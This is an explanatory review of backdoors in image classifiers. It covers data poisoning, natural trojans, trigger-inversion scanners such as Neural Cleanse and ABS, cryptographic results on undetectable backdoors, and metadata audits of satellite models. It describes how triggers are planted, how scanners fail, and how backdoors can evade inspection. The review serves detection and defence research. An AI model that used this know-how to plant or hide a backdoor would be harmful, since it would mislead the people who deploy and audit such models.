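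Five volunteers with only basic knowledge of machine learning used the method on TrojAI models. They judged whether a model was poisoned and were correct in 89% of cases. Five others, who saw only maps of the pixels that mattered most to the model, were correct in 52% of cases. The triggers that the first group built had a 97% success rate on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones.

A workshop version under the same title, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021), reports that triggers built this way on a clean ImageNet classifier produced error rates of 8.04% and 1.84%, so the method fails on clean models. That doesn't mean clean models lack triggers, since the VGG16 patch came from a different kind of search.

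These substitutes are hard to classify as natural or planted, because nobody chose them, yet they seem to depend on the poisoning. The question of whether something was planted has a clearer answer for a whole model than for a single pattern found in it. In the traffic-sign case, a sticker that looks like nothing a saboteur would pick does not clear the supplier, because it may be a by-product of a different trigger that was planted.

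Sun and colleagues conclude that the backdoor in a poisoned classifier is not secret, since anyone who has the classifier can take control of it. Their experiments support this for patch triggers planted by poisoning, but they did not try their method on filters, warps or reflections.

### Owners who plant, and developers who look away

An owner may also plant a trigger in its own model for protection. One such trigger, called a trapdoor, serves as a decoy. An attacker searching for a pattern that flips the model's answers is likely to find the trapdoor, and the owner checks incoming pictures for signs of it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) proposes using planted triggers to watermark image classifiers as proof of ownership, authenticate users and track usage.

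A scanner that reports a trapdoor as planted is correct, but the rule against using any model with a planted backdoor would then forbid the owner's own defence. In this case, the decision should depend on whether the people who run the model know about the trigger and have agreed to it. A supplier who discloses a trapdoor lets the buyer monitor it, while an undisclosed one looks just like sabotage. Even a disclosed trapdoor still causes wrong answers whenever the monitoring misses an attack. Sun and colleagues did not test trapdoors, but their results suggest that planting one might also introduce triggers the owner never chose.

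Suppose a developer notices before training that most of the speed-limit photographs show the same roadside reflector, but leaves them in, perhaps because of a close deadline or to exploit the reflector later. Nobody added or relabelled a photograph, so the resulting weakness is natural in origin. The developer's knowledge matters a great deal for responsibility, but it doesn't change the model. A colleague who never noticed the reflector but ran the same code on the same photographs with the same random numbers would get identical weights, so no test of the weights can tell the two developers apart.

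Intent alone, then, leaves no trace. Tampering might leave one, because it changes the data or the weights.

### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that even tampering need not stand out. They pasted rendered images of hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when a picture contained a hat. An untampered dataset could also contain many cats in hats, and would presumably have the same effect. The tennis ball is a case where an untampered dataset does have such an effect.

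The argument starts from classical statistics, where statisticians can detect corrupted measurements because they know roughly how uncorrupted ones are distributed, for instance along a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, finding a trigger is the same task as finding a feature that predicts a class, and antlers fit that description as well as a yellow square does. The argument rests on examples rather than a theorem, but it is hard to see how a test with no assumptions could tell the two apart.

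Every defence therefore assumes something about the data or the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out how each assumption can fail:

| What the defence assumes | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Doctored pictures form a separate group inside the network | An attacker who knows this and makes them blend in |
| The trigger is small, or has some other known shape | A trigger such as the hat |
| Doctored pictures do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Well-made poison with correct labels |
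| Common features of the clean data are enough for good accuracy | Real datasets, where many useful features are rare |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let A(k) be the model's average output on pictures with a given feature when exactly k such pictures are in the training set. The output here is a margin, which measures how far the labelled class leads the others. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

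s(k) = A(k + 1) − A(k)

In an invented example, 500 doctored pictures move the average margin from −5 to +5, so the average strength is 10 / 500 = 0.02 per picture. The assumption is that, at a chosen value of k, the trigger is stronger than any other feature shared by equally many pictures. An attacker cannot easily violate this assumption, because a working trigger has to raise the margin a lot. If some natural feature raises it faster, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defender has no reason to look for the weaker trigger first.

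To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each setting on random parts of CIFAR-10, usually half of it, and estimated how much each training picture affected each prediction. They then searched for the group of pictures that most strongly reinforced one another, removed the 10% of pictures with the highest scores (20% in one setting) and retrained. The table compares the results in four of the eight settings with those of inverse self-paced learning, an earlier defence that assumes doctored pictures do not improve accuracy on clean ones. The last three columns give percentage accuracy on pictures with the trigger.

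| Poisoning | Share of training set | No defence | Strongest feature removed | Inverse self-paced learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 1.5% | 19.90% | 85.06% | 86.15% |
| False labels | 5% | 12.92% | 83.13% | 85.82% |
| Correct labels, adversarial changes | 5% | 41.89% | 84.79% | 86.11% |
| Correct labels, no adversarial changes | 10% | 52.08% | 84.66% | 71.27% |

The method brought accuracy on triggered pictures to 83–85% in all eight settings and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by roughly 1.6 to 3.3 points. The earlier defence did slightly better in six settings and worse in the two where the attacker used correct labels without adversarial changes.

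The strongest-feature assumption failed in one setting, where 5% of the pictures had false labels. Half the training set already contained so many doctored pictures that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimate barely separated doctored pictures from clean ones, scoring 60.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the score to 99.34. The experimenters could detect the failure from the score because they had planted the trigger and knew which pictures were doctored. A defender wouldn't know this, and so couldn't calculate the score.

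The organisation with the suspicious traffic-sign model would need the supplier's training set to use this method. Even then, the method would not show whether anyone had planted the most exploitable feature. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the method removes 10% of the pictures either way.

### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings, given standard assumptions from cryptography, someone can tamper with a model in a way that even careful inspection of its weights would not reveal.

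They compare an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change any input slightly so that the classifier's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the dishonest classifiers from the honest ones noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. There are separate results for testers with different access:

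| | Tester can only submit inputs | Tester sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Models built on random Fourier features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Can an observer without the key copy the attack? | No, even after seeing examples | Yes, after seeing one example |

One-way functions are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A model with random Fourier features has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and only its output layer is trained. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a more common type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

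The query-only result also limits how far Sun and colleagues can generalize, because a backdoor that only the key holder can use is possible in principle, even if the poisoned image classifiers they tested had none.

Undetectable backdoors severely limit efficient robustness certification. Suppose a training algorithm produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a saboteur has an undetectable backdoor for it that gives every input an adversarial example. An efficient certifier that approved the honest classifiers noticeably more often than the sabotaged ones would distinguish the two, which contradicts undetectability. Any efficient certifier must therefore either approve some sabotaged classifiers or reject nearly all the robust ones. The same holds for any robust training method, including future ones, provided an undetectable backdoor exists for it.

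This applies to certificates for the model as delivered. A user can also average the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this blocks changes below a chosen size, whatever the model contains, but accuracy falls as that size grows. A sticker greatly changes the pixels it covers, so averaging would probably help little with the traffic signs.

### Later replies

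Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, accept that result and change the task. Their defender does not have to judge a whole model, only whether one particular input activates a backdoor. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original classifier f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, an input x* from that distribution.
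3. The attacker builds a second classifier f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and has to work out which.

A rare backdoor is easier to catch, because the classifier's behaviour on other inputs allows the defender to predict what f would have answered on x*. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

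max(½, 1 − c · VC · ε)

where c stands for a constant factor and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Take VC = 1,000 and c = 1 for illustration. If the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If it changes one in a thousand, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss. With limited computing power, defence is still possible for any family that an efficient algorithm can learn. It is impossible, under cryptographic assumptions, for the family of all circuits of polynomial size.

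The trigger has to be chosen at random after the attacker has fixed f. Otherwise the attacker could start from a classifier that already had the trigger and remove it, and the defender could not tell which of the two classifiers came first. Natural trojans raise the same problem, because "original" and "backdoored" describe an order of events, and two classifiers could swap those roles without either one changing. The game also fits stickers poorly. A real attacker picks the trigger, and a natural trigger belongs to f from the start, so the game does not count it as something to catch.

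*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is a reply about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of training examples. Kaneko observes that a training procedure that installs such a backdoor has learned, from examples, the rule for what counts as a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover a rule about as accurate as the one in the model. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

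This result gives some theoretical support to Sun and colleagues' view that the backdoor in a poisoned classifier does not stay secret. The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness of training or optimise the training inputs for the attack. The defender must also already have examples of the trigger, say from an earlier attack, and Kaneko does not address whether anyone can detect that a backdoor exists. The proof applies to any type of network, but the experiments used only language models.

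### How far the theory reaches image models

Goldwasser and colleagues' result for testers who can only submit inputs covers ordinary image classifiers, but a buyer who has the weights can do more. Their result for testers with full access covers shallow models with random features, which *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* describes as not always relevant to modern practice. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that normal networks go through.

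*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend the formal guarantee to modern convolutional networks and vision transformers. In its CIFAR-10 test on a ResNet18, the backdoored model classified 93% of ships with the trigger as trucks. The clean model did the same for 33% of ships with the same trigger, so part of the response existed without the planted backdoor. Overall accuracy was 91% for the backdoored model and 94% for the clean one.

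*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) guarantees that no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from a reference family of classifiers that behave cleanly. But that family need not match what ordinary training produces, so an auditor who knows what ordinarily trained weights look like might still notice a difference. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which studies a stronger statistical guarantee, describes recent results for practical image classifiers as computational or empirical.

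These results concern what a skilled attacker could do, and they do not make ordinary poisoned models, such as Gu and colleagues' sign classifier, undetectable. If a backdoor is undetectable to a tester with the weights, any efficient scanner must find stickers in the sabotaged model about as often as in honestly trained ones, because otherwise the scanner could be used to tell them apart. Whether or not a buyer's scan finds a sticker, the result would therefore be no evidence for or against that kind of backdoor.

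## Searching a model for triggers by optimisation

Those proofs do not rule out tests that work on ordinary poisoned models. A common one, trigger inversion, uses optimisation to search for the smallest pattern that acts as a trigger on a given model. The scanner that found the traffic-sign sticker works this way.

### The smallest mask for each class

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described a scanner that needs only the finished model and some correctly labelled pictures. It treats each class in turn as a possible target t and looks for the mask m and pattern d that minimise

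average over pictures x of ℓ(f((1 − m) · x + m · d), t) + λ · Σ|m|

The first part contains the stamping formula and falls as the model assigns more of the stamped pictures to class t. The second part adds up the mask values, so it rises with every pixel the pattern covers, and λ sets how much weight this sum gets. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the pattern stops working, and if it is too low, the optimiser can cover the whole picture.

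The mask has one value per pixel position, shared by the three colours, while the pattern has a separate value for each colour at each position. For a picture 224 pixels square, the search adjusts 50,176 mask values and 150,528 pattern values, or 200,704 in total, without changing the model's weights.

A planted trigger makes the search easier for one class. If the saboteur's trigger T already sends every picture to class t, then T is itself a solution, and the smallest solution cannot be larger than T. Wang and colleagues write this as

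δ(all → t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all → i) for every other class i

where δ is the smallest change that moves all pictures into a class, and |T| is the size of the trigger. The first inequality follows from what a working trigger is. The second is an assumption about the classes that nobody attacked, and a natural trojan can break it. So a small planted trigger guarantees that a small mask exists, but a small mask does not guarantee that anybody planted a trigger.

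Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a pattern trained into the network, and they describe an adversarial attack as a change to one image that has no effect on other images. A natural trojan fits neither description, which helps to explain why the paper omits it.

### The outlier score

The scanner now has one mask size per class and has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. It uses this score:

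score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the sizes' distances from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The usual threshold is 2, and only unusually small masks count as evidence of a backdoor. Medians work well here because a single tiny mask hardly changes them, whereas it would lower an average and inflate a standard deviation.

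Here are invented mask sizes, in pixels, for three models with ten classes each:

| Model | Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Score of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted trigger | 30, 70, 72, 74, 79, 81, 84, 88, 90, 95 | 80 | 8 | 4.2 |
| One natural trojan | 55, 70, 72, 74, 79, 81, 84, 88, 90, 95 | 80 | 8 | 2.1 |
| One planted trigger, four natural trojans | 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 81, 84, 88, 90, 95 | 70.5 | 20 | 1.4 |

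In the first model, the planted trigger scores 50 / (1.4826 × 8) = 4.2, well over the threshold. In the second, the natural trojan scores 25 / (1.4826 × 8) = 2.1, so the scanner labels a clean model poisoned. The third model contains the same planted trigger as the first, but four other classes also have small masks because of natural trojans. These masks lower the median and widen the spread, so the scanner labels this poisoned model clean.

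The threshold is also lenient when a model has many classes. If the mask sizes in a clean model followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the middle. The chance that at least one class does so is about 21% with ten independent classes and about 90% with 100. Real mask sizes need not follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a guide, but a score of 2.1 is weak evidence even ignoring natural trojans.

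### What ABS adds by examining neurons

An optimiser can also find the wrong pattern. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10, so that the network classified any picture with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of recovering something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing a pattern that probably represented a wing. For the class "deer", it produced what looked like an antler.

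The wing and the antler look like natural triggers that the scanner found in a poisoned model. When the search converges on the wing, the mask for "airplane" may be no smaller than the masks for other classes, so the model passes the scan.

The ABS (artificial brain stimulation) scanner instead starts with neurons inside the network. It runs the network on an ordinary picture, overrides the output of one neuron with a range of values, and records how the class scores change. ABS flags the neuron if it strongly raises the score of one class regardless of the picture. A neuron that has not been compromised may behave the same way if it responds to a distinctive feature of a class, so ABS then uses the flagged neuron to guide a search for an input pattern. It reports the model as trojaned only if the pattern consistently makes the network classify pictures from other classes as the target class.

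Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 benign models. With one picture per class, it detected over 90% of the trojaned models in most settings. It can also find simple filter triggers. The method assumes that one neuron is enough to raise the target class's score, that each target class has only one trigger, and that the trigger works on pictures from every other class. Liu and colleagues say that more advanced attacks may break these assumptions.

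Examining neurons gives the optimiser a better starting point, but it doesn't show where the trigger came from. The second step checks only that the pattern works, so a strong natural trojan passes too. Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 downloaded models of unknown origin and found suspicious behaviour in at least one. That evidence alone doesn't show whether the model had been sabotaged or had an unusually strong natural trojan.

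### Searching beyond patches

A scanner that looks for a small mask will mostly find small masks. Tao and colleagues, who define a backdoor by behaviour instead of origin, built a more general search with two templates. The first is the stamping formula, except that the mask and pattern may depend on the picture:

g(x) = (1 − m(x)) · x + m(x) · d(x)

The second is for changes that affect the whole picture:

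g(x) = Decoder(conv(Encoder(x)))

The encoder is an existing network that turns the picture into a list of features, and the decoder turns features back into a picture. The search adjusts one convolutional layer between them until the rebuilt pictures fool the classifier.

Both templates use the same objective:

average over victim pictures x of ℓ(f(g(x)), t) + λ · k · (D / β)ᵇ

D is the distance between the original and altered pictures, β is the largest distance allowed, k is a scaling constant and b is greater than 1. With invented values of k = 1 and b = 4, the penalty is 0.06 for a change at half the limit, 1 at the limit and 16 at twice the limit. Neural Cleanse adds the same penalty for each extra pixel whatever the size of the mask, so it keeps shrinking the pattern. The penalty here is almost zero well below the limit, so the search tests only whether some trigger for a given class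 fits within the limit, and it needs no comparison with other classes.

The choice of D determines which kinds of trigger the search can find. Tao and colleagues used two other distances besides those for patches and photo filters. If D measures the overall size of the pixel changes, the search finds faint patterns spread across the picture. If it measures the largest change at any one pixel, the search finds overlays and stripes.

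For frequencies, the search converts the picture into a sum of waves, applies the stamping formula to the waves, and converts the result back:

g(x) = DFT⁻¹((1 − m) · DFT(x) + m · d)

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) is the standard way to convert between pixels and waves. The search produced the raindrop-like triggers, which mostly use high frequencies, meaning fine detail. When it had to fool only one victim class, it failed for two of the five class pairs.

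### 315 natural trojans in 56 models

Tao and colleagues ran the search on networks that other people had trained normally. They drew 20 ImageNet networks at random from the 36 on the official PyTorch site and 20 CIFAR-10 networks from two public repositories. They also tested 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs. For each type of image trigger, they tried five or six random target classes for universal attacks and three to five random class pairs for label-specific ones.

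They report 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every model. In the same models, Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and DualTanh, an inversion method that uses smooth curves to approximate a count of changed pixels, found 65. These three older scanners found only patches.

The study was presented at a security conference in 2024. That version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, counts 54 models instead of 56 because it leaves out the two program-analysis models. It still reports 315 triggers, so that total probably never included triggers from those two models.

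The VGG16 patch came from this search. For the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the average attack success rates were:

| Trigger | Change to the picture | What the limit applies to | Universal | One victim class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small fixed patch | Number of changed pixels | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| Dynamic | A patch whose place and content depend on the picture | Number of changed pixels | 83.58% | 89.22% |
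| Input-aware | A pattern whose shape, place and content depend on the picture | Number of changed pixels | 57.73% | 46.99% |
| Composite | Half of the picture replaced | Number of changed pixels | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | Overall size of pixel changes | 31.50% | 44.50% |
| Invisible | Faint noise | Overall size of pixel changes | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| Blend | A transparent overlay | Largest change at one pixel | 86.39% | 94.67% |
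| Reflection | An image as if reflected in glass | Largest change at one pixel | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| SIG | Faint stripes | Largest change at one pixel | 68.65% | 73.45% |
| Filter | A photo filter | Change in features | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| DFST | A style such as sunrise lighting | Change in features | 89.78% | 96.64% |

Tao and colleagues conclude from the low figure for warping that normally trained models have no natural trojans of this type, because the twists that WaNet puts into lines do not occur in real photographs. That fits their view that natural trojans come from the training data. A search could also fail because the template uses one convolutional layer, which only approximates warping. But they had first tested their searches on models with planted backdoors and recovered working triggers, which makes this explanation less likely.

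### How much the count means

The comparison with older scanners reflects both how well each tool searches and how many kinds of trigger it covers. Even a very good patch scanner cannot find a sunrise filter. The gap between 65 and 315 therefore shows that patch scanners miss a lot, but not that the new search is five times better at finding patches.

The universal success rates in the table are also averages of each network's best result among the target classes that Tao and colleagues tried. If a network's five targets gave 94%, 70%, 55%, 40% and 30%, it would enter the average as 94%. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who can choose the easiest class. A trigger for one particular mistake, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, could be much weaker.

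The figures for universal triggers cover the whole test set, including the tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures that already belong to the target class. If the model still classifies all of those pictures correctly, leaving them out lowers the 31.50% for warping to (31.5 − 10) / 90, or about 24%, and the 88.31% for patches to about 87%.

The composite trigger is the weakest part of the count. It replaces half the picture, and Tao and colleagues say it is unsurprising that half an image from another class changes the classifier's answer. In their example, the pattern looked like part of an airplane. Someone shown half a car and half an airplane might well say "airplane". The trigger would then fail their condition that a person would still give the picture its original class.

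Composites count anyway because a natural trojan was valid if it was no larger than the published planted backdoor of the same type, and the published composite attack uses half the picture. This rule makes the comparison with planted triggers fair, but it is a poor guide to what a person would notice or accept. The people who designed those attacks chose sizes that suited their own experiments. If they had published smaller triggers, fewer natural trojans in the same 56 models would have counted as valid.

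The count could just as easily be too low, because the search tried only six of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as targets and used only a handful of distance measures. So 315 is best read as the number of successes in one search, and it can't be turned into a rate of natural trojans per model.

The main finding doesn't depend on composites. Universal patches alone reached at least 75.89% on all 20 CIFAR-10 networks, and almost all of them exceeded 80% on the ImageNet networks. A buyer who scans an honestly trained image classifier thoroughly enough should expect to find a trigger.

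### Settings that change the result

The size limit has the most obvious effect. In Liu and colleagues' tests on VGG19 networks, Neural Cleanse detected every planted trigger that covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. Liu and colleagues made a competing tool, but the pattern follows from the method, because Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small masks and a large planted trigger doesn't produce one. Raising the limit to catch large triggers also lets in more natural trojans, which increases false positives.

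A limit on patch size can also leave a weakness uncounted. Tao and colleagues searched five adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. On the one trained against the strongest attacks, the patch they found was much larger than the limit, so it didn't count, but an attacker with room for a bigger sticker would not be bound by that limit.

The number of clean pictures matters because each one adds a condition the pattern must satisfy. Liu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 picture when it had all 50,000 training pictures, and 20% when it had ten. The 40% above is for the same trigger size, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of models. One likely reason for the drop is that a small pattern can fool ten pictures for almost any class, so the masks of unattacked classes shrink and the attacked class's mask no longer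 stands out.

Tao and colleagues used 300 pictures for most searches on ImageNet networks and 100 on CIFAR-10 networks. Triggers that vary from picture to picture needed 2,000 and 5,000 pictures respectively, because the search has to train a function that generates them. However many pictures the search uses, the success rate on them is a poor guide, because the trigger may be overfitted to them and fail on new ones. The reported success rate should therefore come from pictures that the search did not use.

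A universal scan, which looks for triggers that work on all classes, needs N searches for a model with N classes. A scan of every pair of victim and target classes needs N(N − 1), which is 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for 1,000. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker might restrict a trigger to certain classes to avoid detection, so a universal scan can miss a backdoor like the one in the traffic-sign case.

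A universal trigger with an 80% success rate must reach at least 80% on some victim class, because the easiest class to fool is at least as easy as the average. A randomly chosen pair of victim and target classes may be harder to attack. Tao and colleagues found that label-specific patches on ImageNet networks generally did worse than universal ones, and they suggest that some networks had learned more robust features for the pairs tested.

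Random restarts are the easiest improvement. In the VGG19 with the yellow rectangle, each run had a 40% chance of settling on the wing. If the runs are independent, the chance that three in a row miss the rectangle is 0.4³ = 6.4%, and for five runs it is about 1%. The scanner then keeps the smallest mask that works. It has to give every class the same number of restarts, because extra runs can uncover smaller natural trojans in the other classes too, and rerunning only the suspicious class until its mask looks tiny would bias the comparison.

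The search method also affects the results. Tao and colleagues tried Sun and colleagues' cropping method on a clean ImageNet model and, like Sun's team, found almost nothing, with success rates of only about 2%.

### What the patterns look like to a person

An engineer can learn from a high success rate that a pattern works, but not what the model is responding to. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest effective trigger, so even when it finds a planted backdoor, the recovered trigger may be smaller than the real one or look different from it. In Tao and colleagues' tests on poisoned models, some recovered triggers, including those for composite and invisible attacks, looked little like the originals but had very high success rates, up to 100%.

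The 2024 version of their study adds two experiments that show how much natural trojans can vary in appearance. In one, they trained three networks on different random samples of 80% of CIFAR-10 and searched each for a patch, using the same victim and target classes. All three patches were mostly blue, and each worked on the other two networks, with success rates from 80.90% to 96.30%. Any two of the samples share about four-fifths of their images, so this test has the same limitation as the earlier transfer tests on CIFAR-10.

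In the other, they compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of small squares. The transformer's trigger contained features of the target class. It succeeded 80.40% of the time on the transformer and 72.40% on the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's triggers looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer. An engineer could perhaps describe the transformer's trigger in words and look for the same feature in the training photographs, but would find this hard to do with pixels that look random.

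In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans of three types, with triggers that people can recognise, and checked whether the output of various tools helped people identify them. They tested tools that construct patterns from the model, as trigger inversion does, and 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the model's output. The saliency tools often failed to reveal the trigger even on pictures that contained it. Results on planted, recognisable triggers probably overstate how well tools would work on natural trojans, because nobody chose those to be easy to name.

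## Searching for objects and scene conditions that act as triggers

A trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as a sports field. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues imagine a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Many of the schools in its training set have a sports field nearby and few of the military sites do, so the model learns to treat a field as a sign of a school. It may then label a military site with a field as a school. An adversary who knew this could build a field at a base to make the model misclassify it.

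Such a cue can be strong enough to change the label. As a hypothetical example, suppose 300 of 1,000 training photographs of schools show a field, against 10 of 1,000 photographs of bases. If the model treats the field as independent evidence, seeing one multiplies the odds of "school" over "base" by 30, which adds ln 30 ≈ 3.4 to the log-odds. A base whose other features favour "base" by 20 to 1 starts at −ln 20 ≈ −3.0, so the field moves it to +0.4 and the label flips. Using the field as evidence is sensible for photographs like those in the training set, but it fails on the rare base with a field and on any base where somebody builds one to fool the model.

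### Why a pixel search can miss them

A sports field may cover much more of a photograph than the size limit in trigger inversion allows, and the search is also biased towards smaller patterns. A condition such as the time of day is even harder to find, because early sunlight lengthens each shadow by an amount that depends on the building's height, and no single mask and pattern can describe that. A search for photo filters might find a colour change with a similar effect, but an engineer would then have to guess that the colour change corresponded to a time of day.

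Even a search that can change an image enough to produce a recognizable object may not produce one. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for objects that ImageNet classifiers wrongly associate with a class. They ran the search on an adversarially trained network because they expected an ordinary one to yield only meaningless noise.

Their method splits each class's score into parts. They took the outputs of the network's last hidden layer on the training pictures of one class, multiplied them by that class's weights, and found the directions in which the results varied most. The class score is then a constant plus one contribution from each direction. Starting from a plain grey picture, they changed the pixels to raise one contribution at a time. For "hummingbird", one of these pictures showed a bird feeder but no bird.

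A person then looked at ten directions per class. For each direction, they saw its generated picture, the five training photographs that scored highest on it, and heat maps of what the network responded to. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person checked the results, 322 suspicious features in 233 classes remained.

A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one in another 15%. To test whether a feeder alone could trigger the "hummingbird" label, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. Four networks, three of them ordinary, classified these as "hummingbird". The networks also gave that label to photographs of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class too. The researchers chose only photographs that fooled all four networks, so the results show that the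 error exists but not how often it occurs.

The bees are much better evidence of a trigger than the empty feeders, because a photograph of a bee has a correct class and the feeder makes the classifier choose a different one. Any class it chooses for an empty feeder is wrong, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include "bird feeder". Fountains are a similar case to the bees. Water jets are more common in the training photographs of fireboats than in those of fountains, and the networks classify many fountains with a jet as fireboats.

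To compare models, the team gathered 75 photographs for each of 100 features. A model's score is the chance that it gives a higher class probability to a photograph of the class than to one showing only the feature, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained on the 1,000 classes alone. A version first trained on a larger ImageNet, which has a separate class for feeders, scored 0.910. The additional classes weakened the false associations but did not remove them. The adversarially trained network scored only 0.630, but the team had used its responses to rank the candidate photographs, which probably makes it look worse than it is.

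### An audit by metadata

Reese and colleagues describe a different kind of search, which starts from recorded facts about each picture, such as when and where it was taken. They define a natural vulnerability as a feature of the input that, altered in a specific way, changes the model's label without changing the true class. To measure it, let Y be the true class, Z the attribute and M a marker that equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The effect of changing the attribute from z′ to z on pictures of class y is

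effect = E[M | do(Z = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = z′), Y = y]

where do(Z = z) means that somebody sets the attribute to z and leaves everything else alone. The effect is therefore a difference between two error rates for the same true class.

Auditors cannot retake an old satellite photograph at a different hour, so Reese and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent of the true class and of each other, which they call a strong assumption. If it holds, setting an attribute would give the same error rates as grouping existing photographs by its value, so an auditor needs only a test set with metadata.

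Small groups of pictures produce large differences by luck, so the audit divides the difference by its expected random variation. With m errors in n pictures on one side and m′ errors in n′ pictures on the other, the score is

z-score = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p = m/n, p′ = m′/n′ and p\* = (m + m′)/(n + n′) is the error rate of both groups together. Each group must contain at least five errors and five correct answers.

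Suppose the model makes 60 errors on 200 photographs of bases taken in winter and 120 errors on 800 taken in the rest of the year. The error rates are 30% and 15%, and the combined rate is 180 / 1,000 = 18%. The denominator is √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/200 + 1/800)) ≈ 0.0304, so the score is 0.15 / 0.0304 ≈ 4.9. With ten times as many photographs and the same error rates, the score would be 15.6. A high score therefore means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the error rates show how large it is.

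### The satellite test

Reese and colleagues tried the audit on Functional Map of the World, a set of over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries, sorted into about 60 classes. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on it to 67% accuracy. The attributes they tested were cloud cover, hour of the day, month and map zone (one of the 60 strips of longitude in a standard map grid). For each attribute, they tried many ways of splitting the images in two, such as one hour against the rest of the day, and kept the split with the largest score in either direction.

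For military facilities, the hour from 8:00 to 9:00 scored −14.3 and the band of zones from 36 to 40, roughly 30° to 60° east, scored −15.5. A negative score means the model made fewer errors inside the window than outside it. Reese and colleagues state this for the map zones, and the same convention implies it for the hour. Swapping the two groups would change only the sign, so the audit counts a large score in either direction as a vulnerability. But it seems odd to call the weak condition a trigger when it covers every hour except 8:00 to 9:00.

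Picking the largest score from many windows inflates it. The hour window can start at 24 times and last from one to 12 hours, which gives 288 windows. Adding 72 for the month, 21 for cloud cover and up to 1,560 for the zones brings the total to as many as about 116,000 tests across 60 classes. If no attribute mattered and the tests were independent, the largest score would typically still be around 4.5. A score as high as the 4.9 in the worked example could then occur by chance in up to 9% of such audits. Scores of 14 and 15 are far higher than this kind of selection can produce.

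Repeated pictures are a more serious worry, because the formula treats every photograph as separate evidence and Functional Map of the World often includes several views of the same site. In an extreme case, if there were ten views of each base and the model got all ten right or all ten wrong, the zone score would shrink by a factor of √10, from 15.5 to 4.9. An auditor could avoid the problem by counting sites instead of photographs.

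The independence assumption can also fail. Suppose the model errs on 5% of military airfields and 30% of barracks, whatever the hour. If airfields make up 80% of the bases photographed between 8:00 and 9:00 and 20% of those photographed at other times, and the rest are barracks, the error rate is 10% inside the window and 25% outside it, even though the hour itself has no effect. The two reported results may also overlap, because many imaging satellites pass over each place at about the same local time. If the metadata records universal time, choosing an hour largely means choosing a band of longitude.

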